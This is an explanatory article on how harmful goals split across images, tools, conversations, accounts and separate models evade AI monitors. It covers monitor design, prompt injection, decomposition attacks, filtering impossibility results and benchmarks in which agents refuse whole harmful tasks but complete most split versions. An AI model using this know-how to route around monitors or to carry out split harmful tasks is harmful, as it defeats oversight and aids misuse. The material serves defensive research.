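# Channel hopping: harmful intent split across modalities, tools and conversations, and the monitors that try to see the whole

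## What a monitor of a tool-using AI system can see

Channel hopping means splitting a harmful goal across several channels into or out of an AI system, so that each piece looks harmless where it is checked. A channel can be a type of content (text, images, sound), a tool such as an email account, a conversation, a user account or a separate AI model. A monitor does the checking. It is a second system that reads the first one's traffic, scores how suspicious it is, and can block it or send it to a person for review. How well a monitor handles a goal split this way depends first on what it can read.

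The problem can arise without harmful intent. Suppose someone photographs a bottle of bleach disinfectant next to a bottle of toilet cleaner and asks a chatbot whether it is all right to use them together. A filter that checks only the text or only the image would find nothing unusual, because the question could be about paints or shampoos and the photo shows ordinary household products. Each product is safe on its own, but many toilet cleaners contain acid, and bleach mixed with acid gives off chlorine gas, according to the Georgia Department of Public Health's *Dangerous Household Cleaning Combinations*. The gas from household bottles can cause minor to serious irritation of the eyes, skin and airways, according to the Alabama Department of Public Health's *Don't Mix Household Chemicals* (2025). Harm that appears only when a reader puts two kinds of content together is called cross-modal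 harm.

*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same photo with two different requests. In one, the user wants to clean the bathroom by following instructions that call for both products, and any reader who has the picture and the text can see the danger. In the other, the user asks only to follow the labels. Even with the picture and the text, a reader can't tell whether the user means to use one bottle or both, so Cai and colleagues propose that the model ask. The test set of everyday photos and questions in *When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) targets risks that text-only reading misses, so annotators revised any unsafe case whose risk a reader could reasonably infer from the question alone.

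### The agent loop and two layers of defence

An agent has many more channels than a chatbot that answers questions about photos. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each step, it reads the conversation so far and writes either ordinary text or a tool call, which is a request to a program such as a search engine, a code runner or an email client. Software outside the model carries out the call and appends the result to the conversation, which the model reads at the next step. The loop ends when the agent judges the task complete or finds that it can't continue. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal agents, traces this pattern to a 2023 framework called ReAct, which labels the stages thought, action and observation.

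Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a meeting in the inbox and confirm it. The ordered record, called the trace, might contain the user's request, a search call, the text of three emails, a call that sends a reply, and a delivery notice. The user wrote only the request and strangers wrote the emails, but all of it feeds into what the agent does next. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) starts from this mixture of authors, because anyone who can get text into the trace has a chance to steer the agent.

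Companies usually train such a system to refuse harmful requests and add an external monitor as a second layer of defence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes a two-tier monitor. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation touches on biological and chemical weapons or on hacking. If it does, the text goes to a slower model, which matches the reply to a category in a written list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For biology, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same input.

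Separating the monitor from the model helps when one of them misjudges information that both have. It helps much less when a harmful goal is split across conversations. The model can base a refusal only on its current conversation, and a monitor that reads only that conversation is missing the same facts.

### Where the pieces can sit

The threat model for hacking in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes users who combine permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful workflow. Detecting each kind of split requires a different monitor.

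When harmful intent is split between an image and text, one monitor has to judge the two together. Separate image and text filters, even good ones, will both pass the bleach photo. Sound is another stream to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* system card covers voice models whose safeguards check both the user's speech and the model's during the conversation and can interrupt a reply midway.

Within one agent run, the pieces of a harmful task can be spread across the user's messages, tool results and the agent's own actions. A monitor that reads only the user's messages will miss an instruction hidden in an email. If it reads only actions, it may see the agent forward a file but cannot tell whether the user asked for that. The monitor needs to see the action and enough of the earlier trace to tell who requested it.

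Separate sessions are harder to monitor because a new conversation normally starts blank, so the monitor needs stored records and a way to link them. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fraudulent job applicants who got help with cover letters and interview answers, any one of which an honest applicant might also want. Sometimes the records can't be linked for a technical reason. Developers can send requests to GPT-6 Astra without a lasting conversation identifier, and OpenAI still monitors those requests but can't link them into one trajectory or automatically pause the conversation.

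When the pieces are spread across several accounts, a monitor needs some sign that the accounts belong together, as well as a history for each one. Brown and colleagues assume in their model of the defender that each user has a stable identifier, but they acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts to escape it. Many people may also share one account. A business that builds an app on a model may send the traffic of thousands of people through a single account, so OpenAI lets such customers attach a "safety identifier" to distinguish their end users.

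The widest split is across models or companies. Brown and colleagues consider an attacker who runs a weak model without safeguards on a private machine and has access to a provider's strong, guarded model. The provider's monitor sees some innocuous questions, and the attacker combines the answers on the private machine, where no monitor runs. If the second model belongs to another company, neither company can read the whole record unless they share. Work can also be split between models within one company. The GPT-Live voice models pass more complex tasks to other models, so a monitor of the speech alone would miss part of what happened.

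### View, cadence, scoring rule and memory

Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by three choices. Its view is the part of the trace it reads. Its cadence is the set of moments at which it judges: after every message, say, or only after the agent's own. Its scoring rule turns what it has read into a number, in their tests a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The operator then picks a threshold, and the first message whose score reaches it is the first flag. In symbols, with $C$ for the messages the monitor judges, $\sigma_t$ for the score at message $t$ and $\theta$ for the threshold, the first flag comes at

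$$t^*(\theta)=\min\{t\in C:\sigma_t\ge\theta\}.$$

Designers can choose what a monitor reads separately from what it rates. One monitor in the benchmark reads only the agent's current message and rates the action in it. Another reads everything up to the current message and rates the intent behind all the tasks together. A third reads the same history but rates only what the agent is doing now. The second and third can disagree about the same trace, because a suspicious email in the inbox raises the intent score whether or not the agent acts on it.

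How often a monitor checks an agent's work determines whether it can flag harm in time to prevent it. In one simulated trace from the benchmark, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails out the stolen passwords at message 68. A monitor that reads the record only once, at the end, has the most complete view but is too late to prevent any of this. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra, which looks for agents that overstep their instructions, is a compromise between that and checking before each step. It reads the model's written reasoning, its actions, and the conversation's inputs and outputs. But it runs alongside the agent instead of holding each action for approval, and OpenAI accepts that harm can occur before it intervenes.

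Monitors also differ in whether they keep state, meaning that they store evidence and use it in later judgements. A local monitor judges one message or one conversation at a time, while a stateful monitor carries over information from earlier messages, sessions or accounts, such as the old text or a running score. A monitor that rereads all seventy messages of a trace at every step is still local if it keeps nothing for the next conversation. The stateful defence of Brown and colleagues keeps a buffer of a user's past questions and replies and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. Commercial systems already do some of this. OpenAI mentions automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, though the card gives little detail on how much they store or how far back they look.

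### Counting hits and false alarms

A hypothetical service handles 10,020 agent runs a day, 20 of them harmful. Its monitor scores each run 1, 5, 7 or 9, and the operator must choose the lowest score that raises an alarm.

| Alarm at | Harmful runs caught (of 20) | Recall | Harmless runs flagged (of 10,000) | False-positive rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 50% | 50 | 0.5% | 10 of 60 |
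| 7 or more | 16 | 80% | 500 | 5% | 16 of 516 |
| 5 or more | 19 | 95% | 2,000 | 20% | 19 of 2,019 |

Recall is the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. If the service has staff to review 100 alarms a day (its alarm budget), only the top one of these three settings fits, and at that setting the monitor misses half the harmful runs.

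Papers most readily report AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful run scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across the 200,000 pairs of harmful and harmless runs here, the monitor's AUC is 0.94, which is high, but the monitor still misses half the harmful runs at the only threshold the staff can keep up with.

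The budget is a real constraint. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI reserves in-depth investigation for "a limited subset of cases". Pramod and colleagues account for this constraint in their scoring by reporting recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. That limit is generous for the invented service, where it would allow up to 1,000 false alarms a day. They also avoid measures that depend on how common misuse is. For example, if only 2 runs a day were harmful, recall and the false-positive rate in the table's top row could stay the same, while the share of alarms that were real would fall from 10 in 60 to 1 in 51.

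Two reported rates may also count different things, such as messages and runs. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages and judges 20 messages per run will flag about 9.5% of harmless runs if its mistakes are independent ($1-0.995^{20}$). Mistakes within one run probably cluster, which would lower the figure, but a per-message rate still can't be compared directly with a per-run rate.

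Recall here also depends on what the monitor sees. On a deliberately difficult test set for biology, OpenAI reports recall of 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on replies and 94.8% overall. For hacking, the figures are 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%, so checking both added less than one percentage point to the recall on replies alone. The table doesn't give false-positive rates, so it is hard to say how good either monitor is.

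### Split tasks, planted instructions and jailbreaks

In a decomposition attack, the adversary is the user, who divides a harmful task into requests that together accomplish it, though none does so alone. Each request may deserve a helpful answer, and a model that gives those answers is behaving as its makers intended.

In indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent. An outsider plants an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows it as if the user had given it. The instruction may be complete and blatant, but a monitor that checks only the user's messages misses it because it arrives in a tool result. OpenAI also counts a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions as "direct" prompt injection, but only the indirect kind brings in a third party through another channel. Blocking the account is a sensible response to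 someone who is splitting up a harmful task, but if an injection is mistaken for that, the block punishes the victim.

An ordinary jailbreak puts the whole request in one place and relies on wording to get it past the model's refusals. Some jailbreaks take many turns of probing and adjustment, but a successful one still ends in a reply that is harmful by itself. A local monitor that reads replies therefore has the evidence it needs, and if it misses the harmful reply, a better scoring rule could catch it. A decomposition attack splits the request into separate questions and may never produce such a reply. Brown and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack one input at a time and found the split-up questions significantly harder to classify than jailbreak prompts. Most of the split-up questions were close to benign questions in a model's internal representation.

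## Theory: what checking each piece separately cannot guarantee

A better classifier might catch some of the split-up questions that pass today, but no classifier that judges replies one at a time can guarantee to stop them all, however good it is. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues this using a simple model of a filter. The provider picks a set $P$ of permitted texts. The filter passes a reply unchanged if it is in $P$, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text such as "I am unable to answer".

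### Permitted pieces, forbidden whole

Suppose that arranging pieces $e_1,\dots,e_n$ according to a structure $S$ yields a forbidden text, $w=S(e_1,\dots,e_n)$. If every piece is in $P$, a user can request each one in a separate conversation and assemble $w$ afterwards. The filter classified every piece correctly, so a more accurate one would not prevent this. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of malicious software whose components are all routine programming jobs. A provider could forbid the components too, but it can't do this indefinitely, because every text breaks down into words and finally letters, and a model forbidden to write letters is useless.

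The argument assumes that the filter never sees the pieces together, that the user knows which permitted questions will produce them, and that the user knows $S$. This last assumption is strong. Anyone who can arrange the letters of the alphabet into a forbidden text already has the text, so the model has contributed nothing. Glukhov and colleagues concede this. Their result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that any particular attacker gains anything. The peer-reviewed version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), adds that when replies go to a tool such as an email program, the tool may be unable to combine them, and recommends judging the practical risk case by case.

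They also allow an exception, in which a provider restricts the model to a small collection of approved templates, such as a meeting request with blanks for the sender and the date. If the questions also had to follow templates, and the model always answered the same question the same way, a lookup table could replace the model. The provider could then check every combination of questions and answers in advance. There might be too many combinations to check in practice, and the table would be far less useful than a chatbot.

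*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* studies agents built from several components that each produce probabilities. For one way of combining their outputs, it shows that checking each component guarantees a consistent whole only if the constraints on the whole can be split into separate constraints on each component. They can be split this way if two forecasts must each lie between 0 and 1, but not if the forecasts must add up to 1. Harm is a different property from consistency, but the result suggests by analogy that separate checks work when what is acceptable in one reply doesn't depend on the others.

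*LLM Censorship* contains a separate impossibility result about a single encoded reply. If the user and the model share a reversible code that the filter doesn't know, any permitted text could be an encoded version of a forbidden one, so a strict filter has to permit everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model can apply any such code without error. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover a filter that also reads the user's instructions, but they think such a filter would still be vulnerable to someone combining permitted pieces.

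### Forcing an output or inferring an answer

The alphabet example shows that the 2023 argument has no measure of how much the replies add to what the user already knew. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) supplies one. It first distinguishes two adversaries. A "security adversary" has to force the model to produce a specific kind of forbidden output, as in jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attack either succeeds or fails, and anyone can tell which by looking at the output. The model is secure if no input ever produces a forbidden output.

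An "inferential adversary" wants to learn the answer to a forbidden question, whatever form the replies take, and succeeds when its beliefs about the answer change. A model could stop every security adversary and still teach an inferential one everything it wanted to know. A reply that looks alarming may also tell the attacker nothing new. Any fair test therefore has to compare what the attacker knows before and after the exchange, which is also the idea behind measuring uplift.

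Let $p_{\text{before}}$ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct forbidden answer before asking the model anything, and $p_{\text{after}}$ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

$$p_{\text{after}}\times\ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}.$$

Leakage calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If the attacker's belief in the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is $0.9\times\ln 9$, or 1.98 nats. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the leakage is only $0.009\times\ln 9$, or 0.02 nats. Belief rises ninefold in both cases, so the logarithm alone would score them equally. Glukhov and colleagues multiply the logarithm by the final belief because the second attacker still thinks the right answer is almost certainly wrong and is unlikely to act on it.

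When several answers would be harmful, the leakage is the sum of the terms for each. Unlike mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, leakage doesn't count harmless answers. An attacker who becomes convinced of a harmless wrong answer has learned something as measured by mutual information, but the provider has no reason to prevent it.

### From one question to many

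A provider who wanted a guarantee could set a limit $\varepsilon$ on the average leakage from any single question, where the average runs over the replies the model might give. The limit has to hold for the worst question and for the worst prior belief in some collection of possible attackers. Since an attacker can open a new conversation for each question, Glukhov and colleagues assume that the safeguard can't use earlier ones. They then bound the total leakage $L_k$ from $k$ questions:

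$$L_k\le k\varepsilon+\sum_{j=2}^{k}D_j.$$

The first part is the per-question limit times the number of questions, so ten questions limited to 0.05 nats each may leak 0.5 nats. $D_j$ measures how much the $j$-th reply still depends on the earlier replies once the forbidden answer is known. It is zero if that answer determines all the replies, or if the replies are independent given the answer.

A toy case shows why the second part matters. Suppose a secret is either 0 or 1. The first reply is a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. The second repeats the toss if the secret is 0 and reverses it if the secret is 1. Either reply alone is a coin toss and reveals nothing about the secret, so $\varepsilon$ could be zero, but anyone with both can work out the secret. If learning either value counts as a leak, the pair leaks $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, all of it from the dependence term. A provider who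 has verified only the per-question limit cannot tell how large this part of the total is.

The theorem also has a flaw. Suppose an attacker has 21 equally likely candidates for an answer, and only one of them is dangerous. The first reply reveals whether the right candidate is in a certain group of 11, and the second reveals whether it is in another group of 11. Only the dangerous candidate is in both groups. On average, each reply leaks $\frac{1}{21}\ln\frac{21}{11}$, about 0.031 nats, but the two together leak $\frac{1}{21}\ln 21$, about 0.145 nats. That is more than twice the allowance of 0.062, even though the dependence term is zero because the right candidate determines both replies.

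The error is in the proof's last step, which sums over all answers although the leakage counts only forbidden ones. The bound does hold for ordinary mutual information. It would also hold in this example if $\varepsilon$ had to cover attackers with every possible prior belief, but the theorem lets the provider choose which attackers to cover. The theorem also assumes the $k$ questions are fixed in advance, whereas an attacker can choose later questions after reading earlier answers. These problems strengthen the paper's main point, that harmless-looking replies can add up to more than their separate scores suggest, but weaken its proposed remedy.

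### Randomised response and its price

The mechanism that Glukhov and colleagues offer for meeting a per-question limit comes from survey design. Researchers who ask about embarrassing behaviour sometimes have respondents use a random device, so that no single answer gives anyone away. Here the provider passes on the model's reply with probability $t$ and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as a blank. The right setting is the limit divided by the leakage from the worst question:

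$$t=\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L_{\max}},\,1\right).$$

If the worst question leaks 0.5 nats and the limit is 0.05, $t$ is 0.1, so only one question in ten gets answered, regardless of who asks or what the question is about.

The limit holds only on average, so it gives little protection where one complete reply is enough to do the damage. When a reply to the worst question gets through, the attacker receives the full 0.5 nats. Someone who asks it ten times in separate conversations has a 65% chance of at least one reply ($1-0.9^{10}$). If repeated replies add nothing, the average leakage is about 0.33 nats, within the allowance of 0.5 for ten questions. To hold all ten to a total of 0.05, the provider would need a per-question limit of 0.005 and could answer only one question in a hundred.

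If a blank answer is worth nothing to honest users, the service keeps only a fraction $t$ of its usefulness to them, here 10%. The provider could randomly blank answers only to suspicious questions, but it would then need a classifier to pick those out, and the pieces of a split harmful question look innocent.

Glukhov and colleagues also derive a trade-off for any mechanism that meets the limit. It caps what an honest user can learn at $\varepsilon$ plus two amounts. The first is the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who knew what the attacker believes. The second is what the attacker would learn from the reply about permitted answers. A limit on knowledge about nerve agents should barely restrict a baker asking about yeast, because the questions hardly overlap and the first amount is large. A toxicologist who needs the same fact as a poisoner may be able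 to learn little more than $\varepsilon$. The trade-off is therefore severe for dual-use knowledge but can be loose elsewhere, which leaves room for mechanisms less crude than a lottery over every question.

Experiments with a much simpler kind of secret show a similar tension. In *SNEAK* (2026), a language model has to write a message that identifies a secret to an ally without giving it away to an eavesdropper. The messages that helped the ally most also tended to help the eavesdropper, while vague ones protected the secret but helped the ally less. No model consistently wrote messages that were very useful to the ally and leaked little.

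### The parallel with data privacy

Glukhov and colleagues hope that AI safety will change its approach as data privacy did. Organisations that released personal data used to remove names and other direct identifiers and treat the result as anonymous. This failed because a combination of ordinary attributes can identify one person, particularly when compared with outside records. Likewise, neither group of 11 identifies anyone by itself, but the two groups have only one member in common.

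Privacy researchers responded with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect what an organisation releases. The organisation adds controlled noise to the data or to its answers, and can track the total privacy loss over many queries. On this analogy, a filter that removes openly harmful replies is like the older practice of removing names from data. It blocks obvious disclosures but not those that come from combining pieces that each look harmless.

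The analogy explains the failure better than it suggests a fix. An organisation that publishes a count of patients knows that adding or removing one patient changes the count by one. Noise of a few units can hide that patient and barely affect a total in the thousands. With dangerous knowledge, the fact that needs protection may be what an honest user asked for, and enough noise to hide it from an attacker would also hide it from that user. The AI provider also doesn't know how much a reply will teach a stranger, whereas the organisation knows how much one patient can change its count.

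### A worst case nobody can compute

To set $t$, the provider needs $L_{\max}$, the highest leakage over every question anyone could type and every prior belief an attacker might hold. Nobody can compute that. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee is void, and if it is too high, the service returns blanks to nearly everyone. In their evaluation, Glukhov and colleagues could read the attacker's beliefs directly from a language model answering multiple-choice questions, but a provider cannot do this with a human user. The theory is more useful for stating what a guarantee would require than for building one.

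Measuring leakage becomes more practical when researchers specify the attacker. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) studies secrets held in a model's context, the text the model is given when it answers. The attacker knows the model and the distribution the contexts come from, sends $k$ queries and reads only the replies. For an assistant agent, the queries are ordinary messages and the replies look benign. Because the attacker's knowledge is fixed, researchers can define the best possible attacker and measure what it infers, instead of taking a maximum over every belief an attacker could hold. The measurements are a lower bound on leakage, since someone with access to the model's internals might extract more.

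Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive a minimum number of queries an attacker needs. If each reply carries $I$ nats of mutual information about the target, reducing the attacker's error to $\delta$ takes at least $\ln(1/\delta)/I$ queries. At 0.05 nats per reply, an error of 1% needs at least 93 queries, and halving the leakage doubles that minimum. In their experiments on seven models, which covered several kinds of attack, including attempts to extract hidden instructions, attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer text and a few dozen when they also saw the model's full reasoning. A provider can respond by hiding the reasoning and capping the number of queries, but a cap is useful only if the provider can tell which queries come from the same attacker.

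### Isolated streams and linked conversations

A provider could also answer normally and try to spot the attacker. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a limit on doing this one piece at a time. If the total variation distance between the pieces of an attack and ordinary traffic, as the monitor sees them, is at most $\varepsilon$, then no detector restricted to that view can have a recall more than $\varepsilon$ above its false-positive rate. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities of the same event in the two kinds of traffic. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.02 and a false-positive rate of 5%, recall on each piece can't exceed 7%.

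Raising an alarm when any piece looks suspicious doesn't overcome this limit. With three pieces per run, Hu and Wang's bound limits recall to at most 21%, and the monitor would wrongly flag about 14% of harmless runs if its errors on different pieces were independent. Most of the extra detection comes from tolerating more false alarms.

The theorem is hard to dispute, but it applies only if its premise holds for the traffic in question, and splitting a task does not ensure that. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, Hu and Wang found that a trained detector still recognised crudely split attacks, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84. The AUC fell to about 0.5 only when the individual fragments no longer contained usable evidence. They don't estimate the total variation distance directly. Brown and colleagues found that most split-up questions lie close to benign ones, which suggests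 that the distance can be small in practice but doesn't quantify it.

Neither limit applies to a defender who links the conversations. Each of the two coin-toss replies is indistinguishable from chance, but a monitor that scores them as a pair can detect how they relate. Hu and Wang's bound covers rules that judge single pieces, and they say explicitly that it doesn't restrict a monitor that scores the pieces jointly.

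Linking also lets a provider enforce a leakage limit without rationing answers to everybody. Without linking, the provider has to treat every question as if it might be the last of many from the same attacker. With a history for each user, it could keep a running total, and would refuse questions only from someone whose total approached the limit. Users whose questions leak almost nothing would get full answers. Memory also helps with the lottery. If the provider remembers that a question drew a blank and returns the same blank every time, asking it ten times leaks 0.05 nats on average instead of 0.33, at least until the attacker rephrases it well enough to pass for a new question.

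These gains depend on estimates that the provider doesn't have. To keep a running total, the provider must estimate how much each question leaks, which depends on which forbidden answer the user is after. An attacker can also learn from a refusal triggered by the history that the last few questions were bringing them closer to the answer. Linking makes an attack harder, but it restores a guarantee only if the defender's records cover every route the attacker can use, including other accounts and other companies' models.

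Even a monitor with complete records may be unable to read them. In one of Hu and Wang's tests, cooperating agents produced three fragments that together encoded a harmful program. A monitor that was given all three fragments but not the encoding blocked none of 50 attacks. A second monitor, given the family of encodings, blocked all 50. Hu and Wang treat that result as an upper limit on what decoding could achieve, since a deployed monitor would have to discover the encoding itself.

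## Experiments on tasks split across questions, conversations and models

The theory shows that permitted answers can add up to a forbidden one, but it doesn't measure how much a misuser gains by collecting them. Someone who could have finished the task with a freely available model gains nothing from a provider's stronger one, however many questions it answers.

### Two models that each look safe

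*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that people can misuse a combination of models even when each is safe on its own. The attacker in the paper has a frontier model (one of the most capable available) that refuses harmful requests, and a weaker model that mostly complies with them. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful. The attacker gives the difficult part to the frontier model, which therefore never writes anything harmful, and the easy part to the weaker model.

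One test used 300 tasks, each asking for a program that does a useful job but contains a deliberate security hole. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus completed none of them alone, because it refused. Meta's Llama 2 70B, which anyone can download, completed 2%. Together they completed 43%. Jones and colleagues also had each model do both parts itself, to check whether splitting alone explained the gain. Llama 2 70B then completed 3.3% and Opus still completed none, so most of the gain came from combining the models.

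That pair had the largest gain of the fifteen tested. Mistral 7B, another downloadable model, went from 24% alone to 50% with Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B went only from 25% to 31%. Llama 2 13B never got above 4% with any partner. The weak model has to be good enough to use the help, but a better model also needs less of it. Gains were also smaller on 130 hacking scripts, where the best pair reached 22%, compared with 11% for its weaker model alone.

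Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks, and GPT-4 judged whether the programs worked, because paying security experts to read 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. In a separate test with explicit images, the researchers rated the images themselves, without knowing which system had made each one. Combinations of models succeeded in 14% to 54% of cases, while no single model succeeded in more than 12%.

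Jones and colleagues did not search hard for jailbreaks, and they accept that a good one might beat the combination on some tasks. Brown and colleagues object that later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o don't refuse the example hacking tasks in the 2024 paper, so an attacker could ask the strong model directly instead of splitting the task.

### A test set that can show uplift

Misuse uplift, as Brown and colleagues define it, is the share of harmful tasks an attacker completes with the strong model's help, minus the share the weak model completes when asked directly. For a set of tasks $T$,

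$$\Delta(T)=r_{\text{attack}}(T)-r_{\text{weak}}(T).$$

Whereas the leakage measure of Glukhov and colleagues tracks what an attacker believes, uplift counts finished tasks.

Most existing tests leave no room for uplift to appear. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, most models, including weak ones, score above 80% with a simple jailbreak. On other tests, models almost never refuse. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking.

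Brown and colleagues therefore set three criteria for a question. It must be too hard for weak models, safety-trained models must refuse it, and a strong model willing to answer must be able to get it right. Without the third criterion, a failed attack might only mean that the question had no findable answer.

GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions into more harmful ones, producing 4,800 candidates. Three strong models agreed on the answer to 4,042 of these, and safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of those. The last filter kept only questions that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions. The paper's appendix describes three rounds totaling 7,500 candidates, which doesn't match the 4,800, but about 1% or less survived on either count.

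In the attack, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B wrote the sub-questions and used the strong model's replies to pick a final answer. Each method could call the strong model up to twelve times per question.

| What the attacker does | Correct with GPT-5 | Correct with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Uses the best of four ordinary jailbreaks | 18.7% | 46.7% |
| Splits the question | 50.6% | 46.0% |

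### Why 1.3% is the wrong baseline

The 49-point gap between 1.3% and 50.6% overstates how much splitting helps an attacker. GPT-5 scores 1.3% because it refuses, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The WMDP questions and the rewritten examples that Brown and colleagues print have four options each, so an attacker could score about 25% by guessing at random, without any model.

The uplift from GPT-5 should be measured against the weak model's own score. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the sub-questions, answered them and chose the final option without outside help, it scored between 27.6% and 33.2%, depending on how many sub-questions it used. GPT-5 adds 17 to 23 points to that, which is still substantial but less than half the gain measured against direct questions.

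Refusals also distort the comparison with jailbreaks. A split attack ends with the weak model choosing an option, but a failed jailbreak may end with no answer and score zero, even though a real attacker could then guess. If every failed jailbreak on GPT-5 was a refusal, guessing would raise the jailbreak score from 18.7% to about 39% and shrink the advantage of splitting from 32 points to 12. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best jailbreak matched splitting even without guesses. Splitting had the highest score on three of the seven strong models tested.

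Not all the sub-questions passed as harmless with the strong models either. GPT-5 answered only 48% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%. Splitting also lowered accuracy on ordinary WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 answers readily when asked directly. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack works by getting around refusals, because if it worked by adding computation, it should have helped on these questions too.

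### What fifty questions can support

Each question is worth two percentage points. If a model performed the same on a given question in every run, the standard error from the choice of questions alone would be about 7 points, compared with the 2.2 that Brown and colleagues report with the GPT-5 result. An uplift of about 20 points probably isn't a fluke, but its size is uncertain.

The answer key is another weak point because it rests on agreement between DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1. A mistake shared by all three counts as correct, and questions on which strong models disagree are left out. The ranking of ten models on the final questions offers some reassurance, since it closely follows their general ability in biology (rank correlation 0.94), which would be surprising if much of the key were wrong.

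Multiple choice also makes the attacker's job easier. A person with a harmful project doesn't start with four answers, one of them correct, and picking an option is much easier than carrying out a laboratory procedure. The researchers also made a cybersecurity set, but it has only 15 questions. Uplift on that set was smaller, partly because the strong models refused fewer of its questions to begin with.

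The choice of weak model matters more than any of this. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with larger open models as the attacker's weak model. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both with and without help, although a Qwen3 model also helped to set the answer key, which may inflate its score. Llama 3.1 405B seems to gain 37 points, from 34% to 71%, but it refused some of the questions when asked directly, so refusals lower its baseline, as they do GPT-5's 1.3%. Brown and colleagues expect attackers to remove refusals from open models, which takes only modest retraining.

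So the same 50 questions and the same guarded model can give an uplift of about 20 points or none, depending on what the attacker already has. A provider can't measure its model's uplift once and publish it as a fixed property, because every new open model changes the baseline. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) had weaker models consult GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok-4.3. They counted uplift on tasks that the raw frontier model solves, its aligned version refuses and the weak model fails alone, and found that the results depended strongly on the weak model.

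### Agents that carry out the pieces

An agent can do more for a misuser than answer questions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, ICML 2026) tests this with DecompBench, a benchmark in which agents work in a simulated company with a code repository, a database, file storage and a chat system.

The researchers first catalogued 335 individually neutral actions, such as querying a database or posting a message. They then wrote 101 outlines of harmful schemes by hand, in eight categories that include data theft, harassment and financial crime. Each outline is a graph whose steps depend on the results of earlier steps, so no single action completes the scheme. A program filled in the steps from the catalogue, a language model rejected implausible combinations, and GPT-4o wrote the task descriptions, which the researchers checked. This produced 253 tasks. GPT-4o then divided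 each task into three to nine subtasks, for a total of 1,522.

To check that the subtasks looked harmless, Kothamasu and colleagues showed each one on its own to three guard models, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The three models labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the subtasks benign, and a person who reviewed 150 of them agreed with the labels at least 94% of the time. Even if every flagged subtask belonged to a different task, each model would have flagged nothing in about four-fifths or more of the tasks.

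The researchers gave each of seven agents every task in two forms, as a single request that stated the whole goal and as a series of subtasks sent one at a time. They erased the conversation after each subtask to imitate an attacker who uses a different account every time, so only changes to the simulated company, such as saved files, carried over. A task counted as complete if the outcome passed every check. Fixed rules decided three-quarters of the checks, and GPT-4o judged the rest. In the split form, declining any subtask counted as a refusal.

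| Agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Completed, whole task | Completed, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B (open) | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

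Refusals nearly disappeared for every agent when tasks were split. Of the split tasks that agents didn't complete, 68% to 97% failed because the agent made mistakes, such as sending malformed commands or writing the wrong values. Defenders can't rely on these mistakes continuing as agents improve.

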